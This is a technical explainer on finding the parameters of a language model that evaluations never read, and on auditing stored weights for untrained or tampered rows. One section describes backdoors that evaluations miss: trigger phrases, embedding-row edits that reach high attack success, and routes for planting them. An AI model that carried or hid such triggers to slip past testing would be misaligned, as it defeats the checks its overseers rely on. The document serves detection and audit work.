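# Model parameters that evaluations never use, and how to audit them from the weights alone

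## Why test results can be silent about part of a model

A large language model predicts what comes next in a text, using a long list of stored numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Developers, customers and regulators evaluate a model mostly by giving it test inputs and scoring the outputs. In many models, some parameters affect the output only when an input meets a particular condition, such as containing a given fragment of a word. If no test input meets the condition for one of these conditionally read parameters, the scores do not depend on its value. Anyone who wants to know that value has to examine the stored weights or find out how the developer trained them.

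### The parts of a model

A language model is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the whole set of weights. Its output is a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text, usually common word segments such as "ing" or "pre", and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) writes out this function for the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

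An input embedding table stores one vector, called an embedding row, for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the rows for the tokens in its input and doesn't read the others. Some models also look up a stored vector for each token's position in the text, up to a maximum length, while others compute positions from a fixed formula and store nothing. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. An output embedding table, also with one row per token, is used to turn the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

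Many recent models split the feed-forward step into experts, parallel sub-networks of which only a few run for any one token. A small component called the router picks them. In the notation of Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, the router multiplies the token's current vector $h$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs with weights $g_i$:

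$$y=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{TopK}(W_r h)} g_i(h)\,E_i(h).$$

The unused share can be large. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Each layer has one shared expert that always runs and 384 routed experts, of which six run for each token.

A newer component is the n-gram memory, a large table of vectors that the model looks up by short token sequence. In the design described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a row's address depends only on the token numbers, whereas a router's choice depends on vectors that the model computes as it runs. These tables take up 202.7 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026), but each token retrieves only a small, fixed number of rows.

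Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can change every weight or only a few.

### The independence argument

Take any finished evaluation, and let $D$ be the set of all inputs the model processed in it, including the text that the model generated and then took back in. Divide the weights into two groups: $\theta_R$, those the computation read for at least one input in $D$, and $\theta_U$, those it never read. Then for any replacement values $\theta'_U$ whatsoever,

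$$f(x;\theta_R,\theta_U)=f(x;\theta_R,\theta'_U)\quad\text{for every }x\in D.$$

To see why, follow the computation one step at a time. Every step works on the input tokens, on the results of earlier steps, or on weights in $\theta_R$. The choice of which row or expert to fetch next depends on those same things. Nothing in the first step has changed, so its result is the same; then nothing in the second has changed, and so on to the output. Generated text comes out the same too, given the same random draws, and so does any internal activation that a tester recorded along the way. (On real hardware two runs of the same model can differ slightly through rounding. That noise exists with or without the replacement and says nothing about $\theta_U$.)

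No score computed from these outputs can therefore distinguish harmless values of $\theta_U$ from harmful ones. For a fixed $\theta_R$, the scores are equally likely under both, so they are not evidence for either.

Extending a model's vocabulary adds parameters that a benchmark may never use. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model of 31.7 billion parameters whose developers added 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary, each with a vector of 2,688 numbers. That put 86 million new parameters into the input table. If none of the new tokens occurs in the prompts or answers of an English benchmark, a tester could overwrite all 86 million with zeros, noise, or rows trained for a purpose without changing any score.

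Good scores can be reasonable evidence about the untested rows, because a developer who trained the tested part well probably trained the rest well too. But this inference assumes that the same training process produced both parts, so it fails when somebody altered a few rows afterwards, which is the kind of case an auditor worries about.

Parameters that a broad test never uses can still matter in practice. Suppose one input in a million contains a certain token. A test of 10,000 inputs has about a 99% chance of missing it, but a service that handles ten million inputs a day will use that token's row about ten times daily. Anyone who knows which token it is can also supply it at will.

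### Where the argument stops

The argument covers only weights that the computation truly never read, and several kinds of weight look unread without being so.

Output embedding rows are the clearest case of parameters that every test uses. The model multiplies its final vector by the whole output table at every prediction, and each token's probability depends on the scores of all the others. The vocabulary extension above added a second block of 86 million parameters on the output side, and the English benchmark uses all of them. Some models use a single table for both input and output, which is called tying. In a tied model, every embedding row is therefore used, although a row's effect as an input may still be untested.

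Router weights behave the same way. The router scores every expert to find the highest scores, so it reads an expert's row of the router matrix even if that expert never runs. That expert's own weights stay unread. The first three expert layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception, because a fixed function of the token ID assigns the experts there.

A test can also use parameters without its score depending much on them. Han and colleagues made every lookup in the n-gram tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash return zero. The score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 44.2 to 20.9, while the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 96.4 to 95.8. Although the model normally reads rows from the tables on every token of the GSM8K problems, a tester who looked only at that score would hardly have noticed their loss.

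The largest limit is that most of the weights a model uses on a given token are in attention layers and feed-forward parts that run on every input. These shared weights can still produce quite different behaviour on inputs that nobody tried. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the wrong answer when the question began with a specific short phrase. Such a model got about 88% of ordinary questions right and followed the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase was present. Fine-tuning did not change the embedding table, so the behaviour was in layers that every ordinary question also used.

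An evaluation can leave two gaps. The first is unread parameters, about which the scores give no information. This gap is finite, because someone with the weights and the test inputs can list these parameters and compute the evaluation's coverage, meaning the share of parameters that were read. The second gap is how shared weights behave on untested inputs. The scores do constrain the values of these weights, since most changes to them would alter some output, but their behavior on untested inputs remains open, and nobody can list all the inputs. Full coverage would close only the first gap.

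### Ordinary training, localisation and planting

Here, a capability is something a model can do on some input, whether or not anyone has tried that input. Capabilities and other content that an evaluation misses can come from ordinary training, a developer's deliberate choice, or an attack.

Ordinary training can unintentionally leave parts of a model untested, as when a developer trains on text in many languages but tests in only a few, or trains on long documents but tests on short ones. Sometimes the untested parameters hold something closer to noise than to a capability. *Glitch tokens* are vocabulary entries that make a model's output erratic. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces them to tokens that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model. Tests drawn from ordinary web pages tend not to include them. *Measuring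 Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) searched a web corpus of nine billion tokens for 141 known glitch tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and many of them never occurred.

*Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) reports that several layers of Qwen-3-30B-A3B contain experts that hold useful knowledge but get low scores from the router. The analysis used one model and 1,000 tokens of general web text, and a low-scoring expert may still run sometimes. The result therefore shows that the router can fail to select experts with useful knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge a given test would miss.

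Much stronger evidence that a small, separable set of parameters can carry a capability comes from deliberate localisation, in which a developer trains hazardous knowledge into chosen parameters so that it can be removed. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to the existing 256 in each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and trained the model so that biosecurity text would update only the new ones. They then tested the model with and without the added experts. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, it scored 80.8% with them and 32.4% without them, where guessing gives 25%. About 3% of the routed experts therefore accounted for about 48 of the 56 points the full model scored above guessing. On MMLU, a broad academic test, the scores were 80.1% and 77.2%, so a tester with only those results would have seen a gap of about three points.

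However, evaluations can still use parameters that hold a localised capability. In one of the other models that Jin and colleagues treated, the added experts still received about a fifth of the routing weight on general text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confine a subject to certain attention heads and feed-forward units during the original training, and those units run on every input until the developer sets them to zero. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland and colleagues (2026) come closer to the unread case by training separate modules for separate dual-use capabilities, so that a developer can give different users different access. If a tester evaluates the model with a module switched off, the results provide no information about that module.

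An attacker can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as Khilar's short phrase. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, lists three ways to plant a backdoor: corrupting the training data, altering the weights directly, and modifying the architecture. A backdoor can be in shared weights, as Khilar's was, or in conditionally read ones. Khilar cites an earlier attack, TrojFM, that changed only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens and reached success rates of 93.5% to 98.3%. In a model with separate input and output tables, a test without those tokens would leave such rows unread, so the independence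 argument would apply in full.

The line between accident and attack is not always clear. Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, exploitable shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. Still, whether a flaw was accidental or deliberate affects which evidence an auditor can use. When nobody meant to hide anything, the developer's training data records are a good guide to what an unread parameter holds. Those records are much less reliable when there is an attacker, who may have written or evaded them, and the weights are then the main evidence left.

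### Examining a model without running it

A static audit examines a suspect model's stored weights and configuration without running any input through that model, though it may run other models. Khilar's method runs the trusted base model once to show what its internal vectors look like. It then works matrix by matrix on the weight difference, which is the suspect's weights minus the base model's. The method in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) is a borderline case because a script passes single embedding rows through one component of the suspect's last layer, though it runs no text through the model.

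One reason to audit a model without running it is caution. Organisations often get models from contractors or public repositories and cannot inspect how they were trained. Khilar points out that running such a model means executing something that may do harm on an input nobody has guessed. Bulut's test case is a model that, when triggered, writes code that sends web requests to a different host, which could leak data if someone ran it. Caution matters less when the model is on an isolated machine and people only read its output, because it can then do little damage.

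The other reason is that ordinary inputs may reveal nothing about that part of the model. The trigger in Khilar's main example is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 entries, so there are about six billion billion possible sequences of that length. A tester who does not know the phrase is very unlikely to type it.

A backdoor in shared weights can leave traces on inputs that lack the trigger. Bulut also tried a check that takes little compute and needs no knowledge of the trigger: running the base model and the suspect on six ordinary tasks and comparing their next-token probabilities. A language model given the results flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models, against 40 when given a summary of the weights. So an auditor should also run this check where running the suspect is acceptable and a trusted base model is available. But the check can only work if the backdoor changed weights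 that the six tasks use. In a model with separate input and output tables, a suspect that differed from its base only in the input rows of tokens absent from those tasks would produce identical probabilities.

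## Listing the parameters an evaluation never read

To find unread parameters, an auditor lists every component that the model reads only under some condition, then crosses off the parts that the evaluation reached. This usually takes only the model's files and the text of the evaluation, but for experts, someone has to log which ones the router selects while the evaluation runs.

### The inventory

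The auditor starts with the files that come with the model. The configuration gives sizes, such as the number of tokens and experts. The tensor index names every stored array of weights, and the source code shows which arrays each step of the computation uses. Documentation is less reliable than these files. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, studied how many experts can be deleted from two open models before their coding suffers, and found that secondary sources disagreed by a factor of two about how many experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has. The configuration can also list parts that the model's files don't contain. The Hugging Face page *Qwen3.5-2B MTP head (BF16, single file)* describes a version of a small Qwen model whose configuration lists an extra prediction layer, although its files contain no weights for one.

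| Component | The model reads it when | Record the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding row | its token occurs | tokenised inputs and outputs |
| N-gram memory row | a token sequence with its address occurs | the same, plus the model's address function |
| Stored position vector | the text is long enough | length of the longest text |
| Routed expert | the router selects it | log of routing decisions |
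| Vision encoder | the input includes an image | input types and launch settings |
| Extra prediction head | the serving software switches it on | launch settings |

The input alone determines which token rows, n-gram rows and position vectors the model reads, so the auditor can count them from the tokenised text without running the model. That text has to include everything the model took in: system prompts, the markers that separate speakers, retrieved documents and the model's own answers. An inventory built only from the benchmark questions will wrongly list some rows as unread.

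As an illustration, take a model with 128,256 token rows of width 4,096 and separate input and output tables, and suppose that its test set uses 40,000 different tokens. The unread part of the input table is then

$$128{,}256-40{,}000=88{,}256\ \text{rows},\qquad 88{,}256\times 4{,}096\approx 361\ \text{million parameters}.$$

The evaluation reads 31% of the rows in the input table. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the unread rows would be about 4.5% of all the weights.

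Gaps of that size are realistic. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) deleted 80,000 of the roughly 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing ones that were rare in Estonian and English text, and the model's scores on Estonian and English tests did not noticeably fall. Those tests clearly depended little on more than half of the vocabulary, though this isn't a pure case of unread rows, because the tokenizer could still spell any affected word with smaller tokens.

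Unused experts are harder to list, because routing depends on the model's internal vectors. The evaluator has to record which experts ran for every token at every layer, and an auditor who doesn't want to run the suspect model must get that log from the evaluator. The early layers of DeepSeek-V4 need no log because their expert assignment is fixed. Jha kept such a log for 3.15 million tokens, mostly of code. Every expert in the main layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran at least once, as did all but a handful of the 3,840 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A large test may therefore leave few experts unread.

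Even a few unread experts can matter, because each one is large. One expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 512, or about 3.1 million parameters, as many as 1,536 of the model's embedding rows. The auditor should count parameters as well as components, and report coverage separately for each type of component, because a single overall percentage could hide an entirely untested table.

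### Heads and modules that never ran

Some downloads contain weights that the testing software doesn't load. According to DeepSeek, the published files of DeepSeek-V3 hold 685 billion parameters, with 671 billion in the main model and 14 billion in a multi-token prediction module, which guesses a token further ahead than the next one. Serving software can use these guesses for speculative decoding, in which a faster component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a speed-up of 1.8 times.

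Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a similar head with its own copies of experts. Jha reports that the reference implementation ignores this head when loading the model, so the routing log that showed every expert running could not have included those copies.

A single setting can determine whether the head runs. SemanticDiff's *Add Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) inference support* shows a code change that lets Transformers, a widely used model library, run the prediction modules of DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4. The library had skipped these modules when loading, and the change leaves them off by default. vLLM's *Multi Token Prediction (MTP)* explains that one launch option switches on the DeepSeek-V3 module in vLLM, a serving program. An evaluator using one program and an operator using the other could therefore run different parts of the same downloaded model.

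For speculative decoding, the consequences should be limited. *Improving Multi-candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) explains that the checking step keeps the output distribution the same as the main model's alone. When vLLM filled in the Qwen model's missing prediction weights with random numbers, the main model rejected every drafted token, and the only effect was wasted computation. A tampered head would likewise affect speed but not text, provided that the software applies the check exactly and nobody uses the head for anything else.

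Vision modules have no such protection. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors that the main model processes along with the text, and nothing checks those vectors against a trusted alternative. A text-only evaluation never reads the encoder and may not load it, since vLLM's *Qwen3.6 27B* guide includes an option to leave it out. If the deployed product accepts images, the list of unread parameters should include the whole encoder.

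### Unreachable and unread parameters

Some parameters are unread because no permitted input can reach them. They can't affect a deployment that uses the same tokenizer, software and limits. The other unread parameters are a concern because ordinary inputs may still reach them.

The simplest unreachable rows have no text attached. *From Where Words Come* (2026) notes that Qwen 2.5 Coder has embedding vectors beyond the end of its vocabulary, and that CodeGemma has reserved tokens marked as unused. Other rows are unreachable because of how tokenizers build tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from small pieces of text and joins neighbours following a fixed, ordered list of merges. In an example from Purason and colleagues, a tokenizer splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" to the vocabulary has no effect, because the older merges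 happen first.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, test whether a token is reachable by converting it to text and tokenising that text again. If the same token doesn't come back, they class it as unreachable. Purason and colleagues explain that this works because merges are local, so if a longer text could produce the token, the token's own text would too. Tokenisers first cut text into chunks, though, so a token that passes the test may still never appear if no chunk ever contains its text.

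When developers extend a vocabulary, some of the new tokens can be reachable but unread. Purason and colleagues added 32,000 tokens to the Qwen 2.5 tokenizer for each of 70 languages, then tokenized 10,000 documents in each language. With the usual extension method, merges could not reach 10.5% of the new tokens on average, and 20.9% never appeared in the documents. With their own method, merges could reach every new token, but 7.0% never appeared. A second batch of documents might well contain some of those.

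Which parameters are unreachable can change while the weights stay the same:

- **Tokenizer fixes.** Land and Bartolo at first found Gemma's tokens for HTML tags unreachable, because the tokenizer cut the tags apart before merging. The Gemma team then released a fix, so web code could reach those rows.
- **Library versions.** In OLMo, an open research model, Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks. Many had nevertheless occurred in training. The cause was partly an incompatible change in a tokenizer library, so these rows were unreachable but not empty.
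- **Serving software.** Llama 3's tokenizer normally skips the merges when a whole chunk matches a vocabulary entry, and some of its tokens are reachable only this way. The test above has to run with skipping off, so the auditor must also check whether the deployed software has it on. Software that accepts token numbers instead of text makes every valid row reachable, whatever the tokenizer does.
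- **Context limits.** vLLM's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* guide launches the same model with a limit of 8,192 tokens on some Intel hardware, while the model natively supports 262,144 and a long-context option raises the limit to about 1,010,000. This model computes positions from a formula, so a higher limit exposes it to untested inputs but not to new position rows. In a model with a stored position table, raising the limit could make previously unreachable rows readable.

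An inventory is therefore valid for only one combination of weights, tokenizer, software and settings. The auditor should record all four and repeat the subtraction when any of them changes.

### How often an unread parameter could be read

If a token never occurs in a large test set, it's probably rare, and statistics can put a number on how rare. Suppose that each of $n$ tokens independently has probability $p$ of reading a particular row. The chance of no reading at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

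$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the model never reads a row in $n$ independent trials, the rule of three bounds the rate at which it reads that row at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no readings would be below 5%. For 500,000 tokens the bound is six in a million, so the model could still read the row up to 6,000 times in a billion tokens of use.

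The real bound is looser, because tokens aren't independent. A rare surname may occur ten times in one article and nowhere else, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of documents than the number of tokens. Suppose the 500,000 tokens came from 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each. The rule then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of documents containing the surname. If each of those used it ten times, the model would read the row 60,000 times in a billion tokens, ten times the earlier figure.

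The rule also covers only one row, chosen in advance. With 128,256 rows, some fairly common ones may have gone unread by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of rows gives a bound that holds for all rows at once. That bound is about $14.8/n$, or 30,000 readings in a billion, even if tokens were independent.

Rows that are each rarely used can together account for a meaningful share of new tokens. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting unseen species, can approximate the share of new tokens that will use an unread row. It is the number of rows read exactly once, divided by $n$. If 5,000 rows each occurred once in the 500,000 tokens, about 1% of new tokens from the same source would use a row that the test never read.

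All these figures assume that deployment text resembles test text, so they don't cover deliberate use of a token.

### Why one reading is not a test

A parameter leaves the unread list after being read in just one context, but its effect in other contexts can be very different. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the n-gram memory of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model multiplies each retrieved vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. In one layer, the row for "a good" had a gate energy (the sum of the squared gates over four parallel streams) of 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" but only 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason", a 57-fold difference. A test containing only the second phrase would count the row as read even though it contributed very little. For a typical row in that layer, the gate energy at the 90th percentile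 of its readings was 4.3 times that at the 10th.

A list of unread parameters also misses untested combinations of tokens. A test could read the rows for all four tokens in Khilar's trigger phrase many times without ever containing the phrase.

Software engineers have a similar difficulty with code coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. A statement that never ran is certainly untested, but one that ran may still contain a bug. Ordinary code coverage says little about a neural network, because largely the same lines of code run whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore counted neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes. Its neuron coverage for a test set $T$ is the share of neurons $N$ whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one input:

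$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ f_\theta(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

All 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks.

Neuron coverage differs from parameter coverage because the model reads a neuron's weights even when the neuron's output is below the threshold. The two are closely parallel in one case, when a network's neurons output exactly zero for negative inputs. If such a neuron outputs zero on every test input, its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero, so a tester could replace them without changing any score.

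Critics doubted that high neuron coverage means good testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of neurons, and adds that unusual behaviour can remain after full coverage. The experiments are hard to reconcile with the MNIST figures unless coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold, which would be a weakness in a measure of test quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the limited correlation described in its title.

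Researchers responded with stricter criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several of them and implements them in a tool. One divides the range of values that each neuron took in training into $k$ sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), checks pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers to see whether a change of sign in one independently changes the sign of the other. These criteria are harder to satisfy, but they still sample only a tiny part of what the network could compute.

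*Model Utility Law* (Cao, Ying et al., 2025) measures the share of a language model's neurons that contribute strongly to its answers on a benchmark. A curve fitted to six benchmarks combined predicts a share of about 10% for a model with a perfect score, though the exact figure depends on how many top neurons per layer are counted. The paper treats a low share as a sign of a capable model, but it also argues that a more varied test set should activate more of a given model's neurons, which is close to the software tester's view.

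The critics object to treating high coverage as a pass mark, and their objection applies equally to embedding rows and experts. It doesn't weaken the list of unread parameters, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

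## Telling trained parameters from untrained ones

Some of the unused parameters on an auditor's list were also never trained. They still have their random starting values, or shrunken copies of them, so they hold nothing the model learned. The second step of the audit is therefore to sort the list by evidence of training. For embedding rows, the stored table is often enough to do this.

### What training does to an input row

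Before training, software fills the embedding table with small random numbers. Each training step then runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the next tokens (the loss, $L$), and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient. For the input row $e_i$ of token $i$, the gradient is a sum over the positions where the token occurs:

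$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}=\sum_{t:\,x_t=i}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_t}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $v_t$ is the vector the model looked up there. If the token isn't in the batch, the sum has no terms and the gradient is zero. A stored position vector beyond the longest training text also has zero gradient, for the same reason.

Many developers also use weight decay, which multiplies weights by a number slightly below one at every step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the row of a token that never occurs is, after $S$ steps,

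$$e_i^{(S)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^S\,e_i^{(0)}\approx \exp(-\eta\lambda S)\,e_i^{(0)}.$$

For example, with $\eta=0.0003$, $\lambda=0.1$ and 100,000 steps, the row shrinks to about 5% of its starting length and keeps its direction. Without weight decay, it keeps its starting value exactly.

Rows start with nearly equal lengths. If each of a row's $D$ numbers is random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the row's length (its norm) is about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, and row lengths typically differ from that by only about $1/\sqrt{2D}$ of its value, or 1.1% when $D$ is 4,096. Weight decay shrinks all the untrained rows by the same factor, so their lengths stay nearly equal. In a histogram of row lengths, they should form a narrow peak, close to zero if the decay was strong.

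Parameters can be partly trained, since a token that occurs ten times gets a few updates. Researchers call a token under-trained if it appeared rarely or never in training. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) uses the shortest row in an input as a rough measure of under-training. In their experiments, inputs where a small change in tokenisation had a large effect on performance tended to contain shorter rows.

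### Output rows and tied tables

The output table needs a different test, because the model uses all of it for every prediction. Let $h$ be the model's final vector at some position, $w_i$ the output row of token $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gave to that token. The gradient for the row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\begin{cases}(p_i-1)\,h & \text{if token } i \text{ was the correct next token,}\\ p_i\,h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

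A token that never occurs is never the correct answer, so every step pushes its row slightly away from $h$. All such rows get nearly the same pushes, so they end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

Land and Bartolo use this shared direction to find them. They average the output rows of a set $R$ of tokens that almost certainly never occurred, and then compute every row's cosine distance $C_i$ from that average:

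$$u=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}w_j,\qquad C_i=1-\frac{w_i\cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Good reference tokens include numbered placeholders, rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and tokens for the eleven highest byte values, which never occur in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text.

In a tied model, each token has a single row that gets both input and output updates. A token absent from training gets no input gradient, but output updates still move its row, so the row's length is no longer a reliable sign that the token was absent. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by cosine distance in tied models and by input-row length in untied ones. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reports measurements consistent with this. Of 13 input tables,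 the three tied ones had no rows shorter than half the median length, while the ten untied ones each had at least 278 such rows.

A token's input row can be trained while its output row looks untrained. This happens with a start-of-text marker, which appears constantly in the input but is never the correct next token. A trigger token could show the same pattern if an attacker put it only in the fine-tuning prompts and computed the loss only on the answers. To list unread input rows in an untied model, the auditor should therefore check the input table first.

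### The check against true token counts

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote about "SolidGoldMagikarp", a glitch token from GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo automated the search for such tokens. They rank the vocabulary by one of the indicators above, take the most suspicious 2%, and use three prompts to ask the model to repeat each token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on all three. Prompting requires running the model, so a static audit can use only the ranking.

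The best evidence for the ranking comes from OLMo v1.7, because its developers provided counts of how often each token occurred in training. The indicators correlated with these counts across the whole range, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo confirmed 175 of the 993 most suspicious tokens as under-trained. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, they confirmed 191, so the top 2% of the ranking contained about 92% of the confirmed tokens. However, the model could repeat most of those 993 tokens well enough to pass the test, and the ranking has no natural cut-off between trained and untrained tokens.

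Across the models they tested, confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The main cause seems to be the mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B used the same dataset for both and had only 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo reused that tokenizer with different training text and had many more.

These percentages also mean that removing untrained rows won't shorten the list of unread rows much. In the earlier illustration, a test set left 88,256 of 128,256 input rows unread. Even if 1% of the vocabulary were untrained and all of those rows were unread, about 87,000 trained rows would remain on the list. Most unread rows were trained but belong to tokens that don't appear in the test, such as words in other languages.

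### What the tables of recent models look like

Quemy's survey includes several recent models. The table counts rows by their length relative to the median row.

| Model | Rows in input table | Beyond the vocabulary | Below 1% of median length | Below half of median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 151,552 | 187 | 485 | 1,599 |
| Kimi K3 | 163,840 | 0 | 21 | 1,208 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 129,280 | 0 | 0 | 1,235 |
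| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 243 | 1 | 3,924 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GLM-4.7 is the easiest case because 128 of its rows are exactly zero, and a zero row stores no information whether or not it was trained. The other models have few or no rows near zero. In the four untied ones, between 0.7% and 1.6% of rows are shorter than half the median length. Gemma-4 has no short rows because all its rows have the same length by construction, so the norm can't distinguish trained rows from untrained ones.

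Short rows can be trained. For the two smallest Pythia models, Quemy compared the shortest tenth of the rows with their values before training. Weight decay alone would have left each row's direction unchanged, for a cosine of 1. The measured cosine was 0.02, so training had moved these rows as far as the others. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shortest rows belong to frequent tokens, so an auditor who sorted its rows by length alone would mistake some of the best-trained tokens for untrained ones. Counting how often each token occurs in a large sample of ordinary text would reveal the mistake.

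Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 unusually short embedding rows in gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so these are about 0.5% of it. Finke attributes their shortness to weight decay on tokens that never occurred. A commenter objected that many factors affect length, and that the explanation assumes a particular kind of decay and untied tables. Even without decay on the embeddings, rows that kept a small starting length would still be untrained. The objection matters more if the rows are short for an unrelated reason, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

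Two other studies deliberately added dummy tokens, which never occurred in training, to the vocabulary as a reliable reference. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) designed a tokenizer for English, code and 22 Indian languages. The last tenth of its vocabulary is mostly multi-word phrases. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with tied embeddings using this tokenizer, and another using an ordinary tokenizer of similar size. Far fewer tokens lay close to the dummy tokens in the first model, probably because frequent phrases get more training than the rare word fragments that an ordinary tokenizer adds last.

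*From Where Words Come* did something similar with small models trained on code. With an ordinary tokenizer, prompting confirmed 640 of the 646 most suspicious tokens as under-trained. With a tokenizer that favoured character sequences found in many repositories and programming languages, it confirmed 44. The ordinary tokenizer's vocabulary included names that occurred in a single project. In OLMo, fewer than a fifth of the candidates were confirmed, so a cut-off that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another.

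The paper also states that the rows of its three reserved tokens do not change during training. This can't be quite right, because its models have tied tables, so the output pushes reach every row. The mistake doesn't undermine the results, because the cosine test depends on those pushes.

### Glitch behaviour is a sign of missing training

Poorly trained or untrained embedding rows, along with some ordinary weaknesses of language models, explain a model's strange responses to glitch tokens better than hidden capabilities do.

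Researchers usually define glitch tokens by how models behave when given them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on repeating tokens, spelling them and counting their characters. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens in three vocabularies, or about 4%. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, ran the same three kinds of task on ten models and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of them. They found much higher rates, from 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary.

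Most of these failures can't come from untrained rows. In Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues counted 29,451 glitch tokens, but Quemy found only 3,924 rows below half the median length. At least 87% of the glitch tokens therefore have rows at or above that threshold. Language models often misspell or miscount words they otherwise handle well. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70B version on 15,878, although they share a vocabulary.

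Tang and colleagues propose repairing glitch tokens without changing the model. Their software replaces each one with other tokens that spell the same text, and on average 85% of glitch tokens then pass all three tasks. In one example, a model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. Given the same text as several better-trained tokens, the model correctly described an icon library. It had learned about the library, but the single token's row didn't give it access to that knowledge.

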